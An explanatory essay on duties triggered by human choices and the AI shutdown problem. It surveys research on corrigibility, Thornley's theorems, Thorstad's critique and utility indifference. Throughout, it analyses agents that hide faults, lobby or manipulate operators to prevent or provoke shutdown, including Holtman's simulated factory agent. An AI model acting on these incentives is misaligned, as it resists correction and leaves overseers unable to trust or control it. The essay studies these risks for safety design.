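# Obligations that depend on a human's choice, and the agent's incentive to influence that choice

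## Duties that begin with someone else's choice

A conditional obligation is a duty that applies only if some condition holds. Many of the rules that engineers write for AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own actions in pursuit of a goal, are conditional obligations. Sometimes the condition is a human decision, such as an operator pressing a shutdown button, a customer refusing consent, or a user making a request. A decision that brings a duty into force is called a triggering choice. An agent that can affect the triggering choice can meet every conditional obligation and still get the outcome its goals favour, by steering the person towards the decision or away from it. AI safety researchers have studied this mainly as the shutdown problem, which is the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when instructed, does not try to prevent or cause the instruction, and is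 otherwise competent.

A warehouse robot must power down if its operator presses the red button on its side. A software assistant must ask before it deletes anything, and must leave the files alone if the user refuses. A translation service must provide a translation once the user asks for one. None of these duties gives the agent anything to do before the human acts. But the robot and the assistant gain if the duty never comes into force, so the robot could keep its faults off the operator's screen, and the assistant could word its question so that hardly anyone refuses. The translation service gains when its duty does come into force if its score rises with each finished job, so it could talk users into translations they have no use for.

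### Observing a press and causing one

A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation it can observe. To compare policies, decision theorists assign each outcome a number, called its utility, multiply it by the outcome's probability under the policy, and add the results to get the policy's expected utility. A duty such as "power down if the operator presses" specifies only what the agent does once the operator has pressed. The policy also covers other situations, including the hours before the operator decides, when the agent's actions can change how likely she is to press.

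A probability calculation can treat the button press in two ways, which give different answers. Suppose the robot develops a fault on 10 percent of days, and the operator presses the button on 90 percent of the faulty days and 5 percent of the sound ones. Someone who sees a press should put the chance of a fault at 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two in three. This is conditioning, written P(fault | press). Now suppose a visitor leans on the button by accident. This press is not evidence of a fault, so the chance of one is still 10 percent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(·) for this second case, in which something outside sets the event independently of its usual causes, so the chance is written P(fault | do(press)).

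The same problem arises when the button isn't pressed. Without interference, an unpressed button means the chance of a fault is only about 1.2 percent. If the robot has jammed the button, the chance is still 10 percent, and the operator's warning is lost. An agent can therefore treat the press as evidence to act on or as an event to cause or prevent, and a duty that specifies only whether the press occurs allows both.

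### Duties that never come into force

In textbook logic, "if A, then G" is false only when A is true and G is false, so it is true whenever A is false. This treatment fits commands badly. In *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, Vranas (2008) distinguishes three possible outcomes for a conditional command. You satisfy "if you love me, kiss me" by loving and kissing, violate it by loving without kissing, and avoid it by not loving at all. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2025), in *Trivalent Semantics for Conditional Obligations*, also base their account of "if" and "ought" on a three-valued logic. Two-valued logic doesn't distinguish avoiding a command from satisfying it, so a checker that uses it will report success in both cases.

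Hardware engineers met this problem in practice. They use model checkers, programs that automatically test whether a design meets a formal requirement. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) consider the requirement that an acknowledgment must follow every request. A system in which no request ever arises passes, even if it has no acknowledgment circuit. Engineers call such a pass vacuous. In a case like this one, they can detect it simply by replacing "an acknowledgment follows" with something plainly false and running the checker again. If the requirement still holds, the part about acknowledgments did not affect the result. Gurfinkel and Chechik cite researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, who reported in 1997 that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous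 pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

Those vacuous passes were mistakes. Nothing in the hardware was working to keep the requests away.

### Systems that break their own conditions

That changes in program synthesis, where an engineer writes only the specification and a tool searches for a program that meets it. The specification usually takes the form "assumptions imply guarantees": provided the environment behaves in certain ways, the system will deliver certain results. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, explain the trouble with a football coach who promises the club's owners a win on the assumption that none of his players gets injured. He can work hard at winning. He can also injure one of his own players in the last few minutes, after which he has broken no promise. (Two Italian coaches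 did attack their own players, in 2012 and 2013, though most likely for other reasons.)

In the formal version, a system receives requests and can issue grants. The guarantee is that a grant comes one step after every request. The assumption is that the environment keeps sending requests forever and never repeats a request before receiving a grant. A system that never grants anything meets this specification. Once the first request goes unanswered, the environment may not send another, so it cannot keep sending requests forever. The assumption fails, which makes the implication from assumption to guarantee true. Standard synthesis does not favor a system that issues grants over this one, because it treats only one combination as bad, where the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail, and ranks the other three equally.

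One patch is a widely used restricted form of synthesis in which the system loses if it breaks a step-by-step guarantee before the environment has broken a step-by-step assumption. This rules out the silent system. But when Bloem and colleagues loosen the guarantee from "a grant at the next step" to "a grant eventually", the trick works again. There is no particular moment at which the system has failed to grant eventually, so it can withhold grants for ever without being the first to default.

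The environment in such a specification can be a person. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) describes a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to those a pilot chooses and guarantees a smooth result as long as the pilot's inputs are well behaved. Those inputs depend in turn on the forces she feels, so the stabiliser could push her into erratic steering, after which it would no longer have to guarantee anything. The paper proposes ranking systems by how far they secure the assumptions and the guarantees together, and having the tool build the highest-ranking system the specification permits. A system near the top of the ranking must deliver its guarantees whenever the assumptions hold and must always leave the environment some way to satisfy the assumptions.

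Ranking "the condition holds and the agent does its duty" highest makes sense for grants and flight control, because the designers want the assumptions to hold. It doesn't suit a shutdown button, because it would give a robot a reason to get the button pressed, and nobody wants a robot that either encourages people to press it or hides its faults to prevent them from doing so.

### Keeping a promise is not a good to collect

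In Philosophy News' *puzzling conditional obligations*, the philosopher Richard Chappell describes a structure that fits these duties better. If you make a promise, you must keep it unless the other person releases you, but you have no moral reason to make extra promises just so you can keep them. Chappell suggests that violating such a conditional duty is bad, but complying with it is no better than cancelling it. If complying were good in itself, he argues, you would also have a reason to put yourself in the position where the duty applies.

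Chappell uses the point to question some supposed conditional duties, such as the duty of the rich to give to charity. In his view, this duty was never really conditional on being rich. Giving does straightforward good, so there is as much reason to become rich and give as there is to give once rich. A struggling artist who earns $40,000 and donates 10 percent gives $4,000. If she had become a trader earning $500,000 and donated 1 percent, she would have given $5,000, but most people would have thought her more selfish.

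Chappell's structure helps engineers see that scoring compliance as an achievement gives an agent a reason to create occasions for complying. It gives less protection against an agent that would rather have the duty cancelled. A duty that is neutral between complying and cancelling supplies no reason against cancelling, so an agent whose other goals suffer when it complies will choose cancelling for the sake of those goals. Among people, another duty usually supplies the missing reason. For example, someone who tricks a friend into releasing him from a promise wrongs the friend through the trick, and the promise alone does not account for that wrong.

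### Norm avoidance

Escaping a rule by arranging for it to lapse has recently come to be called "norm avoidance" in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. In *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) describe agents that follow the formal rules but exploit loopholes to get round their purpose. Alcaraz (2026) defines this behaviour and gives tests for it in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg. One of his examples is a driverless tram that must keep to the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. The tram earns more reward by carrying more passengers, so it waits at a stop until it is late, and then speeds. Another example is people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners could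 go outside.

An exception "defeats" a norm when it makes the norm inapplicable. An agent "fails to comply" when it does what the norm forbids, even if an exception applies, but it commits a violation only if no exception applies. The late tram that speeds therefore fails to comply without committing a violation. Alcaraz counts such a step as norm avoidance unless the agent has one of two excuses. The first is that an outside cause defeated the norm and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. The second is that the agent itself defeated the norm while pursuing some other goal by fully compliant means, and could not have reached that other goal compliantly without defeating the norm. (Taken literally, his wording requires both excuses, but his explanation and test cases accept either.) An agent is responsible for the defeat if another available action would have made it less likely.

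He built six small environments with fully predictable outcomes to cover the combinations that the definition distinguishes. The policy that only maximises reward behaved correctly in one of them. His simplest remedy, which behaved correctly in four, puts the agent's aims in strict order: avoid violations, then avoid failing to comply with norms that the agent itself defeated, and only then seek reward. One of its failures involved a car facing a blocked road, where the law allowed it to use the pavement. Because the car had not caused the blockage, the remedy let it mount the pavement even though there was a longer legal route. A second version, which puts reaching the goal and then general compliance ahead of reward, takes the detour and behaved correctly in five environments. The last version also allows non-compliance when the agent defeated the norm in pursuit of another goal, and it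 behaved correctly in all six.

The six cases are the definition's own categories, so a perfect score mostly confirms that the method implements the definition. To learn, the agents also needed signals marking when they had defeated a norm or reached a goal, and outside a toy environment somebody has to supply those signals. In all six cases, the exception is a state of affairs, such as a blocked road or a late tram, and no person decides whether to invoke it.

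### A worked example

A small calculation shows when an agent that always stops on request gains by influencing whether a person makes that request. Continuing its work is worth 10 to the agent, and complying with a request to stop is worth 4. If the agent does nothing to influence the person, the person makes the request with probability 0.5. The agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but either intervention reduces its payoff by 1.

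Leaving the person alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Provoking the request is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 3.6, and deterring it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 8.4, so the agent deters it.

The agent's designers might respond by giving it a bonus whenever it complies with the request. If the bonus is 12, complying is worth 16 and continuing is worth 10, so the agent does best by provoking the request. If the bonus is 6, both are worth 10, and the agent would only lose by trying to influence whether the request is made.

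| What the agent does | No bonus | Bonus of 6 | Bonus of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone (request at 0.5) | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Deters the request (0.1) | 8.4 | 9 | 9.6 |
| Provokes the request (0.9) | 3.6 | 9 | 14.4 |

The rule behind the table is that the agent gains from influencing the choice when the change in probability times the gap in value exceeds the value it gives up to exert that influence. Without a bonus, the gap is 6 and the change in probability is 0.4, so deterring the choice gains 2.4 and uses up 1, for a net gain of 1.4. A bonus of 12 reverses the sign of the gap but not its size, so the agent now gets the same net gain by provoking the choice.

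A heavier penalty for disobedience changes none of the nine numbers, because the agent obeys in every row. At an interference cost of 1, any bonus between 3.5 and 8.5, not just 6, keeps the agent from interfering. This range narrows as the cost falls. At a cost of 0.1, the bonus must be between 5.75 and 6.25, and even 0.1 is high for an agent that exerts influence through a sentence on a screen. Engineers have developed this kind of compensation into a design method, and much of the difficulty is in setting the bonus correctly.

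The bonus of 12 repeats the mistake Chappell describes, because it makes compliance a good for the agent to accumulate. The bonus of 6 makes the agent neutral about the human's choice when everything the agent values is counted, which is a stronger condition than requiring only the duty itself to be neutral.

The other remedies do less well on these numbers. An agent that deters the person still leaves a one-in-ten chance of a request, and the ranking of Bloem and colleagues depends on what remains possible, however unlikely, so it would permit the deterrence. Alcaraz's responsibility test is too strict if the absence of a request counts as what defeats the duty. It rightly makes the agent responsible for deterring the person, but it also makes the agent responsible for leaving the person alone, because the agent could have provoked a request and so made the duty less likely to lapse. Applied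 to a triggering choice, the test would give the agent an incentive to provoke requests.

### When the condition is a person's decision

When an obligation depends on a person's decision, the agent has more ways to change the probability of the condition than it would if the condition were rain. It can change her beliefs, as the robot does when it keeps a fault off the screen, or her wishes, as the translation service does when it makes her want a document she had no interest in. It can change her options by moving the button to another room or placing "no" three menus deep. It can also pressure her by repeating the question until refusing becomes more trouble than agreeing. The calculation above accounts for these influences only through their effect on the probability of the request.

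Some of this influence is welcome. The operator wants the robot to report a cracked brake line, even though the report makes her far more likely to press the button. The user wants to hear that a deletion is permanent before she answers. A good translation service tells a customer if the document already exists in her language, even though the service then loses the job. A designer who forbade the agent to change the probability of a triggering choice would forbid these disclosures too.

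Such a ban would also need a baseline to measure the change from. The worked example assumed one: the request had probability 0.5 if the agent did nothing. There is no such baseline when the operator relies on the robot's own reports, because keeping quiet about its brakes also changes the odds that she will press. Whether her decision is still her own depends on how the agent affected it, and judging that requires a test of legitimate influence, not just a measurement of the change in probability.

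## Why goal-directed agents gain by influencing the shutdown button

In the worked example, the agent gained by deterring a stop request because continuing was worth 10 to it and complying only 4. Those payoffs were assumptions, but several researchers argue that a capable agent with almost any goal will by default value continuing more than complying, and that designers will find this difference hard to eliminate.

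### The default incentive

An agent that maximises expected utility judges every option by its current goal. Switching the agent off usually lowers expected utility, because an agent that isn't running can't work towards anything. Replacing its goal usually does too, so the agent has a reason to prevent both. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) note in *Corrigibility* that this reason remains even when the agent has worked out that its designers meant to give it a different goal, because its current goal doesn't include doing what they intended.

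The problem arises with agents that can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button. Simple programs don't raise it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information about its off switch and no means of interfering with it.

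Soares and colleagues set four minimum requirements for a corrigible agent, one that tolerates or assists correction from outside. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report that they are broken. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new subsystems, so any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

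A designer might try to keep an agent from influencing its shutdown button by penalizing deception and any attempt to block the button. But if the agent expects its programmers to change its goal once they see that they got it wrong, it still gains when they go on believing that they got it right. The penalty for deception then gives it a reason to look for ways of shaping their beliefs that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues object to the search itself, even if it would find nothing. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

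"Corrigibility" also expresses scepticism about making the agent uncertain about its goal. Its example is an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction and has to find out what satisfies them. The programmers expect to correct any alarming behaviour by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

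### Two goals and one button

The 2015 model has three steps. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent observes which and acts again. The first action can change the probability of a press. The programmers supply two utility functions: a normal one, U_N, which is their possibly flawed first attempt at stating what they want, and a shutdown one, U_S, which rewards shutting down. (Soares and colleagues admit that U_S is hard to write. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of its heavy machinery at once.)

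The task is to combine the two functions into one that meets five conditions. The agent must have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to cause it. Any agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands. Apart from these requirements, it should maximise U_N. Nayebi (2026), a workshop paper on machine ethics, still paraphrases these conditions as the definition of corrigibility.

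The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to apply U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. If U_S assigns a high value, c, to shutting down and a lower value to carrying on, the agent always shuts down when the button is pressed. If U_S were the agent's only utility function, the size of c would not matter, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves an agent's choices unchanged. Once U_S is combined with U_N, the size of c matters a lot, because before the button is pressed the agent compares utilities across the two cases.

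Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will pay to prevent the press if c is too low and pay to cause it if c is too high. To see why, compare a default action with one that makes "no press" more likely by an amount δ, at a cost χ (measured by U_N) if the agent keeps running. Switching to the preventive action changes the agent's expected utility by

δ × (value of continuing after paying χ − c) − (default chance of no press) × χ.

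This is the rule used in the worked example, except that the agent now incurs c only if it keeps running. When c is low enough, the first term is larger.

With the worked example's numbers and a cost of 1, the agent prevents the press if c is below 7.75, causes it if c is above 10.25, and otherwise leaves the button alone. If the cost drops to 0.1, the agent leaves the button alone only when c is between 9.775 and 10.025.

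Setting the reward for shutdown too high may be a more dangerous error than setting it too low. An agent that can't press the button itself would then have a reason to do something harmful enough that people will press it.

In this small model, setting the shutdown payoff c equal to the value of continuing removes the agent's incentives to prevent a press and to cause one. In a longer model, the value of continuing changes as the agent works. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has more to lose from a press, so it now has a reason to prevent one, while an agent that suffers a setback may prefer to be shut down. The designer would need a payoff that adjusts as the value of continuing changes. This is the idea behind utility indifference, a scheme that compensates the agent for shutting down.

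The proof also covers some honest conduct. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra trouble to make its subagents corrigible. This effort has a downside for the agent, but it may reassure the programmers and so make them less likely to press the button, which is enough for it to count as a preventive action in the proof. The result shows that the agent has an incentive to change the odds of a press, but it doesn't distinguish manipulation from earning trust.

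### Thornley's shutdown-influencing state

A sceptic could object that trained systems don't maximise a utility function, so theorems about utility maximisers don't apply to them. Thornley asks how much of the result holds under weaker assumptions. His agents have preferences between prospects, but these don't have to fit on a numerical scale. By "preference" he means only that the agent behaves as if it preferred one thing to another.

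He uses "trajectory" for a complete sequence of situations and actions, and "lottery" for a set of trajectories with the probability the agent assigns to each. An agent can lack a preference between two lotteries in two ways. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one lottery will make the agent prefer that one. If it has a preferential gap, it may still have no preference after a small improvement, much as someone who can't choose between two careers may still be unable to choose after one of them offers a slightly higher salary.

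In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent has three options. It can Leave the button alone, in which case it expects a press with probability g. It can try to Prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to Cause one, which raises it to h. These actions change only the probability of a press, not what happens after the button is or isn't pressed, so the model excludes many useful disclosures. For example, a robot that reports a cracked brake line changes both the probability of a press and what its operator will do if she leaves the robot running.

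The First Theorem rests on six premises. For each one, Thornley considers whether designers could build a useful agent that violates it, and whether the violation would keep the agent from interfering with the shutdown button.

| Premise | In plain words | What Thornley makes of giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | Utility indifference does this and shows some promise, but has known failures |
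| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would get or choose at the next step and judges its present actions accordingly | An agent that can't think one step ahead is unlikely to be useful |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care whether it tampered with the button, only about the rest of the trajectory | The natural candidate, but hard to train reliably |
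| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent | Perhaps feasible, but hard to see how it would help |
| Transitivity | If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z | Perhaps feasible, but hard to see how it would help |
| Better Chances | If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y, and the reverse | Minimally sensible action under uncertainty seems to require it |

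Given these premises, an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the unpressed outcome and Cause if it prefers the pressed one.

The proof starts from three pressed outcomes, one for each action. They differ only in whether and how the agent tampered with the button, which the agent doesn't care about, so it ranks them equally. The same holds for the three unpressed outcomes. The agent is in effect choosing between different chances of two things, "pressed" and "unpressed". Looking one step ahead, it treats Prevent as a gamble that gives "pressed" with probability f, and Leave and Cause as the same gamble with probabilities g and h. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers "unpressed" will prefer Prevent, which has the smallest chance of a press, and an agent that prefers "pressed" will prefer Cause, which has the largest. Transitivity and the premise about shifted probabilities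 ensure that these comparisons hold across outcomes that differ only in the tampering. Thornley also assumes that an agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one.

The argument does not depend on how strong the agent's preference is. An agent that finds continuing one percent better than stopping will choose Prevent every time, because it gives up nothing by influencing the choice in this setting.

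### Discriminating and patient agents

A designer could avoid the First Theorem's conclusion by building an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that this is difficult if the agent must also be competent. It adds a premise called Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps, so an agent that lacks a preference must be indifferent.

An agent whose job is to discover facts can have a short run or a long one, and it finds between zero and five facts in either. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. Since it prefers a short run with four facts to one with three, it must also prefer the short run with four to the long run with two. The agent can therefore be indifferent between any given run and at most one run of the other length. There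 are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, so it is indifferent in at most six and has a preference in at least 30. Each preference gives it a reason to change the odds of a button press whenever the press determines which of the two runs it gets.

Thornley concedes that the example is neater than a real agent. A useful fact-finder only needs to prefer more facts in most cases. But an agent with few preferences among runs of the same length would be a poor tool, and if an agent satisfies Completeness and has many such preferences, it will also have many preferences between short runs and long ones. His later work drops Completeness by training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths.

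Influencing the operator usually takes time and computing power that the agent could otherwise use for its job. The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will sacrifice for this influence, which depends on its patience, meaning its willingness to give up something now for more later. An agent with no patience would be of little use. Every action begins a new timestep, so the agent would consider only the next one, and Thornley expects that it would seem to us to be flailing wildly.

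His example again uses the fact-finder. Suppose it would rather find no facts now and 101 at the next step than 50 now and none at the next step, which requires little patience. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down right after finding 50 facts and sitting idle for one step first. It must then prefer "none now, 101 next, then shut down" to "50 now, then shut down". So it would give up all 50 facts, along with the resources for finding them, to delay shutdown by one step.

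The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice. If it values a fact at the next step half as much as a fact now, the 101 later facts are worth 50.5 present facts to it, so it will give up 50 present facts for them but not 51. If it values a later fact nine tenths as much, it will give up 90. A perfectly patient agent values both equally and will give up 100.

Even an agent that is exactly indifferent between shutting down now and carrying on as it is will prefer one or the other in different situations. Because the agent is patient, some exchange of less now for more later would improve carrying on, and the agent would then prefer it to shutting down. Some exchange of more now for less later would make carrying on worse, and the agent would then prefer to shut down. It will therefore accept a loss to avoid shutdown in some situations and to cause it in others.

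The Third Theorem ranks trajectories and gives the most that an agent would sacrifice to influence the button. Whether the agent interferes also depends on whether it finds a way to do so while giving up less than that. A designer who relies on impatience would have to keep the actual sacrifice required above that limit at all times. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, treats the theorems as evidence of a trade-off, in which the discrimination and patience that make an agent useful can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

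### Wanting to continue, and wanting to stop once asked

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how strongly these arguments support the claim that it is hard to design competent agents that would shut down on request when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He doubts that agents would resist shutdown by default, because an agent can have many goals at once. Staying switched on may help with one goal without helping with the whole set, particularly if the set includes respect for people's preferences. A catastrophe would also make many goals harder to achieve.

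In his main objection to Thornley, Thorstad argues that the First Theorem deals only with the agent's unconditional preference, in a situation where nobody has asked it to stop. An agent with a strong unconditional preference for continuing might still prefer to stop once asked. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something revolting on a walk and drops it when its owner asks. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating the thing and a conditional preference for dropping it if asked, and the two don't contradict each other.

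He therefore adds a first step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The agent takes in the request, then chooses between Prevent, Leave and Press (his name for Cause). He argues that the request changes two things.

A shutdown request can change what the agent expects to happen. A person who asks for a shutdown probably has a reason, so the request is evidence that continuing could end very badly, especially if people can also express how worried they are. Many agents that wanted to continue a moment earlier would now rather stop. Such an agent can satisfy all six of Thornley's premises. Because it now prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed, the First Theorem implies that it will help bring about the shutdown.

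The other change concerns the premise that the agent doesn't care about tampering as such. Without a request, the agent may be indifferent between two trajectories that differ only in what it did to the button. After a request, only one of those trajectories involves defying it. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences will not be indifferent between them, so it violates the premise and the theorem no longer applies to it. Thorstad accepts that someone could rescue the argument by assuming that future agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. He asks for a defence of that assumption, because an agent that sometimes fails to do what we want is still very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

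Thorstad also redefines the problem by dropping the requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown. He sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging people to stop it if its actions are heading for disaster. This change permits honest warnings, but it also permits the behavior that Soares and colleagues feared, in which the agent does damage to get the button pressed, unless some other rule forbids the damage.

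### Whether training can supply the aversion

Thornley had already considered agents that dislike tampering with the button. Developers could place an agent in a setting where it can block someone's way to the button, and give it less reward whenever it does. After enough rounds, the agent would reliably let the person through. The developers would then have seen it avoid one kind of interference, but they would have to guess whether it would avoid others. A capable agent could also hide behaviour that people would object to, use misleading arguments to dissuade them from pressing the button, make promises or threats, enlist other agents, or build a decoy button.

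Developers could train an agent against each known method of interfering with the shutdown button and still not know whether it had learned a general aversion to interfering or only an aversion to those methods. If it is averse only to those methods, it still gains from interfering by any other method, and by the Third Theorem a patient agent will make sacrifices to find one. The aversion could also be general but too weak. It might hold throughout training and then fail when the agent meets an opportunity far larger than any it met before.

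Thorstad replies that nobody would need to train this aversion unless agents were already disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. His reply works better against the argument he is targeting than against Thornley's. The First Theorem requires only that the agent have a preference about whether it continues, and an agent with generally decent aims can have one. Such an agent might respond at once to a warning of disaster and still steer its operator away from a routine update that would interrupt its work.

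A related dispute concerns how far training carries over to new situations. Thorstad examines an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume, roughly, that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that does best on the situations it covered. If one of these functions favours shutting down in a new situation, swapping the values it gives to shutdown and to another state the agent could keep returning to produces an equally likely function. This new function favours staying on if the agent cares enough about the future. Each additional state of that kind supplies another such function, so the more of these states there are, the less likely the agent is to prefer shutdown.

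Thorstad rejects the starting assumption because, he argues, current models learn features such as theft and danger and apply them to new cases. His example is an unattended albino snake. If the assumption were right, a system that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about whether to steal the albino snake.

This seems right about theft, and it counts against treating all the candidate reward functions as equally likely. Thornley's worry still stands, because he claims only that developers can't tell which aversion they have produced. He also thinks that "button manipulation" is too complex a concept for any simple formula to capture. A truthful report that reassures an operator may look almost the same as a slanted one that does so, because the difference lies in what the agent left out. Models trained on large amounts of human writing have many examples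 of manipulation to learn from, which helps Thorstad's case, but a model can recognise manipulation without being averse to it.

### Influence before anyone has asked

In Thorstad's model, the request comes before the agent's choice. The dog in his example prefers to eat the food unless told to drop it, and prefers to drop it when told. A dog with both preferences could still carry the food behind a hedge before its owner looks round, to avoid being told to drop it.

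The same is true of an agent that obeys every request. We can move Thornley's state back one step and replace the press with a request to stop. The agent can now leave the operator alone, discourage her from asking, or encourage her to ask. It compares "she doesn't ask, and I continue" with "she asks, and I stop". Its conditional preference determines what it will do if she asks, but not which of these outcomes it prefers. If it prefers the first, and has no objection to influencing her as such, the First Theorem applies again and the agent discourages the request. Thorstad expected an objection because tampering after a request defies the person who made it, but that reason doesn't apply before a request is made.

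His own definition of the shutdown problem includes this case, because it requires the agent to shut down when asked and separately requires it not to try to prevent requests. His added step addresses the first requirement but doesn't model the second. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make the same distinction when they describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Tests can also cover only the first requirement. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work and checks whether they halt, so the request arrives regardless of what the agent did beforehand.

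Thorstad's two considerations can still give an agent some reason not to influence the operator's choice before she makes a request. If the agent is unsure whether continuing is a good idea and could learn something from a request, it has a reason to let her make up her own mind. That reason weakens as the agent becomes confident that it knows better. Respect for people can also extend to how they reach their decisions, and an agent with that kind of respect wouldn't hide a fault to avoid a request. But this respect involves an aversion to manipulation, which goes beyond a preference for stopping once asked, and developers would have to instil it under the difficulties that Thornley describes.

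Another proposal has the same gap. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove versions of Thornley's first two results, assuming that a person's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent. To avoid these results, they let the preference about shutdown depend on the instruction, so that "shut down" means she prefers shutdown and "don't shut down" means she prefers the agent to stay on. They then give the instruction lexical priority, so no gain on the task can outweigh obeying it. They add that such a preference is hard to learn from data about people's choices.

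Lexical priority rules out evading an instruction once it exists, but the agent still has an incentive to influence which instruction it gets. Obeying "shut down" and obeying "carry on" both satisfy the priority in full, so the agent prefers whichever instruction is better for its task, which is usually "carry on". The priority can even strengthen this incentive. Suppose designers implement it as a rule to maximise the chance of complying, and the agent is certain that it can carry on but only 99 percent sure that it can shut down cleanly. It then has an overriding reason to make sure that nobody tells it to stop.

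## Compensating the agent for being shut down

A designer could compensate an agent for whatever it loses when somebody shuts it down. This would remove the agent's reason to influence a shutdown request instead of forbidding the influence. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed this in a 2010 technical report under the name utility indifference.

### Why a fixed payment fails

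In the worked example, a bonus of 6 made complying and continuing both worth 10. Suppose the agent then finds a better way to work, so that continuing is worth 14. If it leaves the person alone, it expects 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12. If it gives up 1 to lower the chance of a request from 0.5 to 0.1, it expects 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 12.6, so it again does better by deterring her. If a setback instead makes continuing worth only 6, the agent does better by provoking a request. Leaving her alone yields 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, while giving up 1 to raise the chance of a request to 0.9 yields 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.6.

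*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent with this problem. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars in each. It earns 1 for each electric car and 2 for each petrol car, but petrol cars earn −2 after people press a button to stop petrol production. Without lobbying, people will press the button at the end of step 6. In any step, the agent can build one car fewer and use the capacity to lobby for a later or earlier press. Holtman gave the agent perfect foresight, so the simulations show which behaviour earns the most in this small world, but not whether a trained system would discover it.

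Each step of delay is worth 10 to the agent because it can build ten petrol cars instead of ten electric ones, and it gives up only one petrol car for each round of lobbying. With no lobbying power, the agent built petrol cars until the button was pressed and electric cars afterwards. When each round of lobbying could delay the press by a tenth of a step, the agent lobbied once and gained one more step of petrol production. When each round could delay the press by one and a half steps or more, the press never came. When each round could delay it by five steps, the agent lobbied in only one step out of five to prevent the press. The agent never disobeyed the button in any of these runs.

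Holtman then tried fixed compensation by changing what an electric car earns after the press. With lobbying power set at 0.6, he ran seven values from 0.5 to 3.5. The agent lobbied for delay at 1.5 and below, and for an earlier press at 2.5 and above. It did not lobby at 2.0, which is what a petrol car earned before the press. Values very close to 2.0 should also work, since the agent has to give up a car to lobby. Designers would have to know this number before they started the agent. If people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about the number instead. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution, which is to have the agent compute the balancing amount itself at the time of the press.

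### How the agent computes the payment

Carey and Everitt set out utility indifference as an algorithm. The operator's instruction is H, which is 1 for "carry on" and 0 for "shut down". The agent has a normal score, R^N, and a shutdown score, R^S. For each first action it could take, it works out how it would behave after either instruction, and then it computes

payment = E[R^N | H = 1] − E[R^S | H = 0],

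where E stands for the expected value. This is the expected score if no shutdown request comes, minus the expected score if one does. The agent adds the payment to its shutdown score whenever H = 0 and chooses the first action with the highest total. (The published formula adds the payment to the normal score, but only adding it to the shutdown score produces the cancellation that Carey and Everitt describe.) The total is

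P(H = 1) × E[R^N | H = 1] + P(H = 0) × (E[R^S | H = 0] + payment) = E[R^N | H = 1].

The agent's expected payoff no longer depends on the chance of a request. In the worked example, when the value of continuing rises to 14, the payment rises from 6 to 10, and both answers are worth 14 to the agent. Deterring the operator would leave it with 13.

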